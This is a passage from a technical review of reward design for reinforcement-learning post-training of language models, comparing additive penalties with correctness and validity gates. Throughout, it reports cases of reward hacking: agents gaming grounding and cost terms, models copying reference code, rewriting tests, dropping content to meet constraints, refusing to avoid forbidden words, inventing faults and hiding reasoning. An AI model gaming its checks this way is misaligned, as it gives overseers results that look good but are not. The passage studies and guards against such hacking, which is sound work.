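| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 |

The additive reward gives a short wrong answer the same score as a long right one. To fix this, Liu and colleagues tried giving the length point less weight before they changed the form of the reward. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit. With the conditioned reward, lowering the weight in steps from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong answers.

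The next table compares the ordinary and conditioned rewards, both with a weight of 1. "Separate" means the trainer normalized the correctness and length scores separately, as in *GDPO*.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | MATH accuracy | MATH over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| Sum, ordinary GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| Conditioned, ordinary GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
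| Sum, separate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| Conditioned, separate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

With ordinary GRPO, conditioning raised accuracy on AIME but slightly lowered it on three of the other four benchmarks, and the average over all five stayed at 68.3 per cent. With separate normalization, the average rose from 68.9 to 70.3 per cent. The largest gain was 4.6 points on AIME, equivalent to between one and two of its 30 problems.

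The effect on length is much clearer. Under ordinary GRPO, the conditioned model exceeded the limit on AIME about 14 times as often as the model trained with the sum. That suits a developer who prefers short answers but cares more about correct ones, though it would be a poor outcome for a rule that every output must obey. The correctness gate in this design still gives an overlong correct answer half the maximum reward, and it gives wrong answers no reward for staying within the limit. Liu and colleagues didn't test a validity gate, which would have given an overlong correct answer zero.

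### Rewarding good reasoning only in right answers

A correctness gate can also stop a model from earning reward for an argument that sounds plausible but fails. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 105 problems, each with three linked parts. The last part usually asks for a proof, so a language model decides whether the answer is right and also rates the reasoning p from 1 to 5. A right answer earns

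0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

and a wrong one earns 0. They compared this hard gate with a soft gate, which allowed wrong answers some reward, and with an ungated weighted sum.

| Gate | Accuracy | Problems right, of 46 | Reported hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

The model trained with the hard gate solved two more problems than the one trained with the soft gate and three more than the one trained with the sum. The hard gate's score averages three training runs, whose models solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. Other reward settings mattered about as much as the gate. Tu and colleagues kept the hard gate and tried eight other combinations of the formula's two constants, which were 0.6 and 4 in the main comparison. Accuracy ranged from 39.37 to 42.75 per cent, and three of the eight combinations did worse than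 the soft gate.

Tu and colleagues define the hacking rate as the share of wrong answers whose reasoning the judge rated 3 or higher. A hard gate sets the reward for those answers to zero, but it doesn't prevent the judge from giving them a high rating, so a measured rate of exactly zero would be surprising. It also conflicts with another of their results. The ratings are whole numbers. If no wrong answer had a rating above 2, and every right answer had a 5, the average rating would be

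0.4565 × 5 + 0.5435 × 2 = 3.37

The hard gate's reported average is 3.89, so the zero can't be the number of ratings behind that average. It is more likely the reward for wrong answers, which is zero by definition.

The training set-up limits where the gate could have helped. Tu and colleagues sampled only two answers per problem. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages in a group of two are always +1 and −1, or both zero, so only the order of the rewards matters. The judge could rate a wrong answer no higher than 3, so a weighted sum of the same two parts would give a wrong answer at most 0.3 and a right one at least 0.7. Right answers would therefore rank above wrong ones with or without the gate.

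The designs therefore differ only when both answers are wrong. The sum reinforces whichever wrong proof reads better, while the hard gate makes no update. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time produces two wrong answers in about half of these pairs, so this difference is a plausible reason for the result, although two or three problems are too few to establish it.

### A search agent that learned to look well behaved

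Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, gives a detailed account of an additive reward that failed. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions with a search tool. The model was already receiving a graded correctness score, F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. But two models with the same accuracy could behave very differently, with one searching for evidence and the other answering from memory. Verma therefore added four terms for behaviour:

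reward = F1 + grounding − cost − redundancy − malformed calls

Each added term has its own weight. Grounding measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages. Cost counts searches and turns, redundancy penalizes repeated queries, and the last term penalizes tool calls that the program can't parse. The training software passed the reward function only the finished transcript and the reference answer, so the function had to compute all four behaviour scores by parsing text.

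The model's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8 per cent of held-out questions at step 500, but on only 19.9 per cent by step 1,000, even though the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score stood at about 88 per cent. At step 1,302 the outputs grew long enough to hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit to see whether it was the cause, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

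Verma concludes that the model earned points for good behaviour without doing the harder work of answering correctly, and that changing the weights would only have moved the problem. The figures at step 1,000 suggest a more specific mechanism. The model was making about one search per question, which kept the cost and redundancy penalties low, and an answer that copies words from the retrieved passage scores well on grounding. Many of the questions need two or three searches, so searching only once would lower accuracy. Verma writes that the model learned to "search a lot", which doesn't fit a rate of about one search per question.

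The replacement was a correctness gate. If b is the sum of the four behaviour terms, with the penalties counted as negative, the new reward is

F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × b

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This is the smooth gate described earlier, which rises from 0 for a completely wrong answer to 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the hacking stopped after this change.

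The gate removes the reward for a well-grounded wrong answer, but it also removes the penalties, so an answer with an F1 of zero loses nothing for malformed tool calls or repeated searches. If the penalties are large, the gate can also discourage right answers. When b is below −1.37, a perfect answer earns less than zero, while a completely wrong one still earns zero. The safe approach is to keep the weights small enough to rule this out, or to leave the penalty for malformed calls outside the gate.

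Verma worked alone with one or a few GPUs, and changes unrelated to the reward had larger effects than the 6.9-point fall in exact matches. Allowing the agent four turns per question raised accuracy by about 15 points on questions that need several searches. Verma also reports that the ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed when the evaluation grew to 500 samples. The account is good evidence that a weighted sum can reward a model for getting worse, but weaker evidence that the gate alone fixed the problem.

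### Whether a gate has to be smooth

Verma's main argument for the smooth gate is that it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient training doesn't need a differentiable reward. F1 isn't smooth anyway, because it depends on a count of matching words and jumps whenever that count changes.

A hard gate would still give a signal to an answer that is almost right, because F1 also appears outside the gate. Verma's other reason, that a hard gate gives such answers no signal, would hold if the gate multiplied the whole reward. Suppose the reference answer is "April 1912" and the model answers "1912", which has an F1 of 0.67. With a hard gate that opens only for a perfect answer, it would still earn 0.67, compared with zero for a completely wrong answer. The smooth gate makes a modest difference by adding 0.44 × b, which favours the near miss with better behaviour.

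The experiments don't show a general advantage for smooth gates either. Tu and colleagues got their best result with a hard gate on a right-or-wrong score. Li and colleagues found that a hard gate did worse than their multiplier when the task score was continuous. They trained a chat model with reward-model scores scaled from 0 to 1, and subtracted a length penalty only from answers above a threshold. Every threshold they tried gave lower task rewards than training without a length penalty, and answers became shorter than the original model's. Their multiplier matched the task reward of training without a penalty and controlled length less aggressively than the hard gate.

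Li and colleagues blame the discontinuity, but a more exact explanation is that the jump goes in the wrong direction. For example, an answer of average length might have a multiplier of 0.75, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.25, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Task score | Penalty above the threshold | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

With the threshold, the slightly better answer gets a much lower reward, so the model benefits from staying just below the threshold. The multiplier keeps the answers in the right order. In the chat experiments the length term was far weaker, and crossing the threshold would have lowered the reward by only about 0.001. A drop that small can still reverse the order of two answers with similar rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify it.

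A validity gate also makes the reward jump, but in the direction the designer wants. If task scores are never negative, passing the check can't lower the reward. The designer therefore doesn't need to smooth v, but should worry about any threshold that makes a better output earn less.

### Results that favour addition

Some evidence favors addition instead. The driving experiments by Girgis and colleagues directly compared a validity gate with addition, and training on the gated score did slightly worse than training on the best fixed-weight sum. However, both training methods lowered the model's overall score.

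Work on PrAg-PO, another policy optimization method, found that simple additive format rewards were often the best choice. In the same work, a rule limiting the text after the answer caused training to collapse early. Such a rule can reject a correct, readable answer for one extra sentence at the end, so what a rule requires may matter as much as how it enters the reward.

These results are consistent with the Countdown-Code experiment. A model gains little on the task by leaving out a tag, so even a modest additive reward can teach it to include one. In Countdown-Code, rewriting the test program turns almost certain failure into success, and a modest penalty is too small to offset that gain.

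### Conditions that favour each design

The choice between a gate and a penalty depends on how useful an invalid output still is. If a malformed tool call won't run or a file won't open, the output is worth nothing, so a validity gate that sets the reward to zero fits. If a person or a second program can still use the output, an additive penalty can reflect the lost value. For example, a λ of 0.2 suits an untagged answer that has lost about a fifth of its usefulness. The grader must be able to read invalid outputs for this to work. Otherwise, they all receive the same fixed reward, as they would under a gate.

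The designer should also estimate how much a model could raise its task score by breaking the rule. When that gain is large, as on Countdown-Code, λ has to exceed it. If the designer can't estimate an upper limit for the gain, a gate is safer.

A gate gives a model less to learn from when few of its outputs pass the check. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of its answers right, among valid and invalid outputs alike. If 95 per cent of its outputs pass, about 98 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one output that earns a reward under a gate. If only 5 per cent pass, the figure drops to 15 per cent. A penalty, or a gate with a small floor, gives the model something to learn from in the remaining groups.

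The choice between a gate and a penalty may hardly matter when violations are rare and most groups contain only right answers. In such a group, GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives a lone violation the same advantage under both designs.

A check that is accurate enough at the start of training can become misleading later. Suppose it catches every violation and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good outputs. When 20 per cent of outputs break the rule, about 7 per cent of the rejected outputs are good. Once training has reduced violations to 1 per cent of outputs, about 66 per cent of the rejected outputs are good.

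When a check wrongly rejects an output, a gate removes the whole reward. A penalty with a small λ removes less, but only if the trainer skips dividing by the standard deviation or normalizes the scores separately. An output that wrongly passes the check keeps its full task score under either design, so changing the formula doesn't fix that error. A gate therefore suits a program that parses a file or a tool call better than a language model's opinion of style. If the check is less reliable, reading a sample of rejected outputs late in the run will show whether they still contain real violations.

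The choice of design depends partly on whether the scores are binary or graded. With right-or-wrong task scores, a validity gate rewards only outputs that are both right and valid. With graded task scores, it also preserves the ranking among valid outputs, provided no score is negative. When the second score is graded, as length and resemblance to human work are, a continuous multiplier avoids an arbitrary cut-off. A correctness gate suits a quality that matters only when the answer is right, such as brevity, but it is a weak way to enforce a rule that every output must obey.

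The table applies these conditions to some common cases.

| Case | Reasonable starting point | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that must run, model usually passes | Validity gate | A failed call is useless and the check is exact |
| Tool call that must run, model rarely passes | Gate with a small floor | A pure gate would leave most groups without any reward |
| Answer tags, with a second way to extract the answer | Additive penalty | An untagged answer keeps most of its value |
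| Short answers preferred, correctness more important | Correctness gate or continuous multiplier | A short wrong answer should earn nothing |

The conditions can conflict. On Countdown-Code, cheating earned a high reward, which favours a gate, but the check was a discriminator that could make mistakes, which favours a penalty. A graded multiplier is a compromise. If the discriminator gives an honest solution 0.4 when it deserves 0.5, the solution loses a fifth of the reward it should have received, whereas with a pass/fail cut-off at 0.45 it would lose all of it.

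## Ways models have satisfied the check without doing the task

A check can produce a false pass, accepting an output that breaks the rule or defeats its purpose, or a false failure, rejecting an output that obeys the rule. Both errors matter more under a gate than under a small penalty, because a gate makes the whole task score depend on one pass/fail result.

### What a checking error costs

If a check wrongly fails 5 per cent of valid outputs at random, it rejects 50 out of 1,000. If 800 of the 1,000 have correct answers, about 40 of the rejected outputs do too.

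| Design | Total reward, perfect check | Total reward, faulty check | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 800 | 760 | 5% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.2 | 800 | 790 | 1.25% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 800 | 750 | 6.25% |

The gate removes a rejected output's task score, while the penalty subtracts λ from it. The gate therefore reduces the average reward more whenever the average task score of rejected outputs is above λ.

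Random errors don't change which behaviour earns the most reward, but they add noise. In a group of eight valid, correct answers, this check rejects at least one about 34 per cent of the time. The group then pushes the policy away from a good answer, when it should have produced no update.

Errors in the check do more damage when they follow a pattern. Suppose the check accepts whole numbers and decimals but not fractions, and 5 per cent of the problems have answers like 1/3. Under the gate, the right answer 1/3 earns 0, the same as the wrong answer 0.33, so the model learns nothing from these problems. With an additive penalty of λ = 0.2 and a grader that can read fractions, 1/3 earns 0.8 and 0.33 earns 0.

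A gate can also make faking a pass more attractive than an additive penalty does. Suppose a model's honest output has a task score of 0.7 but fails the check, while a fake that passes has a task score of 0.4. The fake earns 0.4 under both designs. The honest output earns 0 under the gate and 0.5 under a penalty of 0.2, so faking earns a higher reward only under the gate.

### Text that the rule didn't cover

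*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained maths models of up to a trillion parameters without human-written examples of reasoning. The reward gave one point for a right answer and one for the right format. The paper compared two format rules on a 104-billion-parameter model. The looser rule required only a block of reasoning between thinking tags and allowed anything after it.

Under the loose rule, outputs quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the raw text and found that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. The stricter rule required a second pair of tags around the answer, followed by the end-of-text token, which a model produces to stop writing. This rule prevented the growth, and the researchers used it in all stages of training.

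The flat reward suggests that the garbage earned nothing extra and that the loose rule only failed to penalize it. The training method may have encouraged it, though. In its first stage, *Ring-Zero* summed the update over all tokens without dividing by length, which gives long outputs more weight. Garbage after a correct answer also receives the same positive advantage as the answer.

The published formula is a sum, so as written it is not a true gate. But Tang and colleagues write that only properly terminated outputs receive any credit. If that is true, the reward was a gate with a floor, giving 2 for a valid right answer, 1 for a valid wrong answer and 0 for any invalid output. The early collapse in the PrAg-PO work suggests that a rule about trailing text can also be too strict.

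*RLAR* (2026) reports that three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each trained with a different reward model, scored 0.00 on GSM8K because they used the wrong answer marker. The instructions for GSM8K were to put four hash signs before the answer, while those for another set of maths problems were to put the answer in a box. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models had learned to use the box for both.

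*RLAR* calls this format hacking, but a simpler explanation is that the reward models ignored the difference between the markers. The test's own answer check worked like a gate and produced the zero, so the zero doesn't show whether the models' arithmetic was right.

### Obeying the constraint and dropping the content

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with added constraints that a program can verify, such as including exactly five numbers. The usual reward is the share of constraints satisfied, with no score for the task itself, so an output can earn full reward without answering the request.

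They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. A separate language model rated from 1 to 10 how well each output answered the request. The table gives averages over the five configurations.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Share of constraints as reward | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

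The benchmark they used, IFBench, scores only the constraints, so the drop in quality appeared only in the separate ratings. They found the same pattern in three pairs of published OLMo 3 models, where the version with further reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, had already observed that one large model tended to prioritize the constraint over the instruction, and proposed adding a reward based on human preferences.

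In an extreme example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a released model, answered a request that required exactly five numbers with only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This satisfied the constraint, but its quality was rated 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

Yoon and colleagues first tried rewarding outputs that were probable under the starting model, given the request without its constraints. The trained model then produced repeated phrases, which are highly predictable. CALIF replaces this open-ended reward with a range. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The average log-probability per token of each answer, given the request alone, sets the two ends of the range:

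1. An output below the range keeps its constraint score.
2. An output within the range gets an extra 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint.
3. An output above the range gets 0, however many constraints it satisfies.

The upper limit is a true gate, added to block the repetition that the first repair had caused. It depends on a single sampled answer, so it could also reject a good output that is more predictable than that sample. CALIF preserved answer quality but raised constraint satisfaction by only 7.7 points, compared with 18 points for the constraint reward alone.

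### Refusing to answer as a way to avoid forbidden words

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) trained models to stop revealing facts about ten famous people, including Karl Marx and Bruce Lee. The models were still supposed to say something useful about the wider subject. The simplest reward was 1 if the output contained no word or phrase from a forbidden list and 0 otherwise, so a refusal earned as much as a useful answer.

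The second reward added pressure against refusing:

F × (0.4 + 0.6N)

F is the forbidden-word check, and N is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the output is not a refusal. This reward is a true gate with a floor, so an output without forbidden words earns 0.4 if it is a clear refusal and 1 if it clearly is not. The third reward gave refusals 0 and used a language model to score everything else, giving full reward only to a useful answer on the broader topic that revealed nothing about the person.

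The table shows how the trained models answered new questions. All the models were first trained on examples of broad answers. Each figure is a median over the ten people, and one answer can count in several columns.

| Reward | Parameters | Useful on the broader topic | Reveals facts | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words only | 0.5 billion | 5.8% | 2.5% | 98.3% |
| Forbidden words only | 1.5 billion | 1.7% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
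| Forbidden words only | 3 billion | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| Forbidden words only | 7 billion | 95.8% | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| With anti-refusal term | 0.5 billion | 90.8% | 57.5% | 20.0% |
| With anti-refusal term | 1.5 billion | 97.5% | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| With anti-refusal term | 3 billion | 95.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| With anti-refusal term | 7 billion | 97.5% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Language-model score | 0.5 billion | 98.3% | 0.8% | 70.8% |
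| Language-model score | 1.5 billion | 99.2% | 3.3% | 60.8% |
| Language-model score | 3 billion | 98.3% | 1.7% | 82.5% |
| Language-model score | 7 billion | 98.3% | 1.7% | 77.5% |

With the forbidden-word check alone, the two smallest models refused or avoided nearly every question. The largest model usually answered, but half its answers revealed facts about the person. A word list can't cover every alias or paraphrase, so an answer can pass the check and still reveal those facts.

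The anti-refusal term made the small models useful again, but they revealed far more. It failed completely in small models that had not first practised on broad answers. Among those with 1.5 billion parameters, the median rate of refusal or avoidance was 100 per cent. When asked how the Industrial Revolution influenced Marx, one such model apologized, described its programming and ethical standards at length, and offered to help with something else. This boilerplate contained no forbidden words, and the classifier did not count it as a refusal.

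The classifier also made the opposite mistake. In an experiment that rewarded refusals, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative," and the classifier labeled the answer a refusal.

A standard benchmark for this kind of forgetting did not expose the problem. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the forbidden-word reward improved the forgetting score the most, even though most of the answers were refusals or evasions. Balbastre and colleagues found the differences by having a separate language model label the answers.

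The language-model score worked best. The avoidance label includes changing the subject, and nearly all of the avoidant answers were useful, so this score's high avoidance figures don't mean the model simply refused. But this reward could also be exploited easily, as when a generic passage about martial arts, with questionable details, earned the full score of 1.0 as a reply to a question about Bruce Lee.

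### Valid structures with nothing in them

A check on structured data can accept an output with no real content. A JSON object, for example, can have all the required keys but empty or generic values. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) warns that rewards for tags, keys and length can't distinguish text based on the prompt from filler, and adds a score from a stronger language model. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) uses a pass/fail check for the tags and a separate reward that compares the object's contents with a reference. Both measures are precautions, and neither paper reports a model that learned to submit empty objects.

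In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification states what a program guarantees, and the verifier proves that the program meets it. The two-word specification "ensures true" guarantees nothing, so every program meets it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a weakness of using the verifier's result as a reward, and adds a measure of how much a specification rules out.

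The reward first requires the specification to compile and pass verification. It then measures the share of deliberately wrong results that the specification rejects. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, one test pairs the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 with the wrong result 100. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element accepts this pair, but adding the requirement that the result be in the list makes it reject the pair. The verification gate remains, but passing it with an empty specification no longer earns a high reward.

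### Empty, invented and mislabelled reasoning

Shao and colleagues used a true gate to train the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2. The format check looked for two set phrases and a boxed score. The verifier's reward was the result of that check multiplied by

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

Neither factor tested whether the faults listed by the verifier were real, so, as mentioned earlier, a verifier could invent faults and still earn full reward if its score was right. It could also earn at least 0.5 on every proof by always answering 0.5, since the experts' scores were 0, 0.5 or 1.

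Shao and colleagues call the invented flaws a critical vulnerability but don't report how often they occurred, so their account is a warning about a true gate rather than a measured case of hacking. After they added the rating of the analysis as a third factor, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores were no less accurate. A second model supplied both the ratings used in training and the quality figures, so some of the gain may reflect quirks in how that model rates analyses.

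In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents and scored each attempt from −1 to 1 against a list of criteria. They used an additive penalty of 0.6 for an empty reasoning trace, to stop models from leaving out their reasoning as a shortcut to meeting safety constraints. They anticipated this shortcut but don't report how often models took it.

By the break-even rule, dropping the reasoning would still increase the reward if it raised the share of criteria met by more than 30 percentage points. The check tests only whether the trace is empty, so a single filler word would avoid the penalty. CantoneseLLM v2, a Cantonese language model, did produce placeholder reasoning. Unfinished attempts received a fixed −0.5, but a finished attempt that meets fewer than a quarter of the criteria scores below that, so a model would score higher by running out of tokens.

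One baseline in *RUBAS* is a true gate made only of pass/fail checks. On a harmful request, the agent earned a reward of 1 if it finished, refused and called no tool. On a harmless one, it earned 1 if it finished and called any tool. Harmful requests made up 85 per cent of the training data, so an agent that always refused would earn about 0.85 on average.

With this reward, GLM-4.7-Flash collapsed in all three runs, and its score on a tool-calling test fell from 68.4 to 0.0 per cent. Its outputs were mostly repetitive text or lacked tool calls. Two other baselines also collapsed on this model, including one that didn't use reinforcement learning, so the gate may not have been the cause. The same gate lowered Qwen3-8B's score only from 83.7 to 80.8 per cent.

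To discourage empty reasoning, *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies the scores for the decision whether to reason, the quality of the reasoning, and the answer, then adds a separate format score. A lucky guess on a hard problem makes the product zero, so it earns only the format score. This explains the design but isn't evidence that models were guessing.

A tag can also misdescribe the text that follows it. Some models can answer with or without a reasoning stage, and training may give correct answers a higher reward if they skip it. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) warns that a model can then write the "no reasoning" tag and reason anyway. One remedy is to limit the length of answers that carry this tag, but a limit generous enough for hard questions leaves room for hidden reasoning on easy ones, and a tighter limit would reject legitimate answers to hard questions.

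### Gates added as a repair

*Kevin* (2025) describes a stricter gate that developers added after models cheated. The task was to write fast programs for graphics processors, each matching a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. An early 7-billion-parameter model often called or copied the reference instead of writing its own version. If one rollout in eight does this and the rest fail, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, so the update reinforces only copying.

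The developers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. It wrote some code of its own but replaced only the simple operations. The operations worth speeding up still ran in PyTorch. The developers then gave a reward of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators. The file check used by Tan and colleagues similarly removes the reward for plain text saved under a Word document's name.

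*CARE* provides evidence that such a gate can help and that a faulty one can do harm. In one example, the task was to write a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script", so the model returned Python code. In another, the model answered an Arabic prompt with a mix of Arabic, Chinese characters and symbols. In both cases, Li and colleagues' judge model added a Resist check, a new constraint that acts as a veto.

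They tested the veto separately from the rest of their method on a 7-billion-parameter model. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| New constraints, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| New constraints, as a veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Veto, judge has no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

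The veto did better than averaging on every test. But when the judge had no reference answer, the model did worse than with the fixed rubric on two of the three tests. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1 per cent of the judge's decisions when it had a reference and 67.1 per cent when it didn't. Li and colleagues note that a veto amplifies the effect of any wrong constraint. Without a reference, the judge probably vetoed some good outputs, which lost their whole reward, though it would also have missed real violations.

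### Testing a check before training

Most of these loopholes can be found by working out from the reward formula the easiest output that would pass the check. The table shows the results for the original rewards, before any repair.

| Source | Cheapest output that passes | Reward | Type of reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balbastre and colleagues, word list | One-line refusal | 1 out of 1 | Check alone | Observed |
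| Balbastre and colleagues, anti-refusal term | Polite boilerplate | Up to 1 out of 1 | True gate with a floor | Observed |
| Yoon and colleagues | Five numbers and no answer | 1 out of 1 | Check alone | Observed in a released model |
| Tang and colleagues | Right answer, then garbage | 2 out of 2 | Sum, as written | Observed |
| Shao and colleagues | Right score, invented faults | 1 out of 1 | True gate | Warning |
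| Loye and colleagues | Safe actions, one word of reasoning | No deduction | Additive penalty | Warning |

A designer can test a new check in five steps:

1. List the cheapest outputs that could pass, and score each by hand with the complete formula. If one earns more than the model's honest attempts earn on average, the reward needs changing.
2. Build a set of hostile samples that should fail. These can include empty fields, generic filler, repeated tags, text after the answer, refusals and copies of the reference.
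3. Collect unusual outputs that should pass, such as fractions, extra blank lines or a forbidden word used in an innocent sense.
4. Run both sets through the check. The false-pass rate is the share of hostile samples that pass, and the false-failure rate is the share of valid samples that fail.
5. Fix the errors and run both sets again, because a stricter rule may stop a cheat and reject good outputs as well.

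Huang and colleagues' method is a good model for the second step. Before training, they ran each program to get a correct result, then had a language model change only that result in ways that a weak specification might miss. When a specification rejects every test, either the specification is good or the tests are too easy, so they had a language model look for remaining weaknesses and generated more tests when it found some.

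If a check passes all 60 valid outputs in a representative sample, it could still wrongly fail about 5 per cent of valid outputs overall. That rate is probably below 1 per cent if the check passes all 300 in a larger sample. When 15 of the 300 fail and all 15 are fractions, the designer can correct the rule. If the failures have nothing in common, a small penalty or a more reliable check may be the better choice.

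If even one hostile sample reliably passes the check, the check is worth fixing before training starts, however low the overall false-pass rate, because training makes successful cheats more common. With the 512 rollouts per step used for R1-Zero, a trick that appears in one output per thousand turns up about once every two steps. If that output is the only one in a group of 16 to earn a reward, its advantage is +3.87.

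When the check is a language model or classifier, the designer should also evaluate outputs with a second judge that isn't part of the reward. Balbastre and colleagues could detect the boilerplate because they labelled the final answers with a different model from the classifier used in the reward.

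## Training a model that often fails the check

A gate rewards an output only if it is valid and right, so rewards can be very rare when training begins. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's outputs pass the format check, and 20 per cent of those have the right answer. The gate then rewards 1 per cent of outputs. The chance that a group of eight outputs contains any reward is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 per cent. In the other 92 per cent of groups, the rewards have zero variance and produce no update.

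The table shows how this changes with the pass rate if accuracy stays at 20 per cent.

| Outputs that pass | Rollouts rewarded | Groups of eight with any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 8% |
| 25% | 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% | 57% |
| 90% | 18% | 80% |
| 100% | 20% | 83% |

An additive penalty gives the model a training signal from the first step. With λ at 0.2 and a grader that can read invalid outputs, about 89 per cent of groups contain more than one reward level, assuming invalid answers are also right 20 per cent of the time. If the grader can't read invalid outputs, the figure drops to 34 per cent, and about three-quarters of those groups contain no answer that the grader marks as right, so their updates teach only the format.

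Learning the format first can still be useful, because more answers reach the grader. It helps much less if the model can rarely do the task. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will have no right answer in 99 per cent of groups of eight attempts, even with perfect formatting.

### Format points that rise while accuracy stays flat

Verma describes a reward that adds a few points for format to a larger score for correctness. When the model can't yet solve the problems, the format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. The total reward rises, so training appears to be working, and people often report the result as a software bug.

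Verma's remedy is to count the format points only when the answer is right. This removes the misleading rise in reward, but a model that never answers correctly then gets no reward and learns neither the format nor the task.

Verma acknowledges this limit later, when warning about correctness gates. If the score that controls the gate is zero on almost every rollout, the gate removes every other signal too. A hard gate on either correctness or validity therefore suits only a model that already passes the check sometimes.

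For agents that use web pages, Verma recommends rewarding valid tool calls even when the task fails. This conflicts with the earlier advice to reward format only when the answer is right. Verma's rule is better for a cold start, because an agent can't attempt the task until it can write a working call.

### Why a low starting rate is hard to escape

Let s be the probability that a rollout earns the reward. Reinforcement learning moves the parameters in the direction ∇s, so s grows at a rate of |∇s|², which equals s²|∇log s|². Supervised training on right answers follows ∇log s instead, and s then grows at a rate of s|∇log s|². Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, use these rates to compare how long each method takes to escape a cold start. If |∇log s| stays at 1, the time needed to raise s from s₀ to one half is

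reinforcement learning: 1/s₀ − 2

supervised training: ln(1/(2s₀))

Starting from a success rate of 1 per cent, reinforcement learning takes 98 units of time and supervised training takes 3.9. Starting from 0.01 per cent, they take 9,998 and 8.5. A hundredfold drop in the starting success rate therefore makes reinforcement learning about a hundred times slower, but only about doubles the time for supervised training. A real run can do worse than this because it has to estimate the gradient from samples, while the calculation uses the exact average gradient.

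In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a task that resembles a strict format check: the model had to produce one exact film quotation and earned nothing for a near miss. They ran reinforcement learning on three versions of each model: the released model, one first trained on supervised examples that included the quotation, and one first tuned to suppress the quotation. The suppressed versions scored 0.00 per cent both before and after reinforcement learning. For the other two versions, the table gives the share of outputs that contained the quotation.

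| Model | Before RL | After RL | With examples, before RL | With examples, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Qwen2-7B showed no progress for about 40 steps before it learned the quotation. However, there is no universal threshold. Another 7-billion-parameter model started at a similar 3.9 per cent on one competition maths problem and reached only 10.2 per cent.

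### Checking the prompt, the length limit and the checker

A low pass rate sometimes has a simple cause, such as a token limit that is too low. In one of Verma's early runs, on an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every output, so none could pass. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the share of unfinished outputs to about 3 per cent, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

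The checker may also be stricter than the task requires. Lin and Ie compared two rewards for prompted models. One required the ending of the output to match a set string exactly, including spaces. The other accepted any output whose last answer block contained the right answer. Qwen 3 8B never earned the strict reward during training, so it learned nothing from it. The table shows the model's final accuracy, which they measured with the looser check in both cases.

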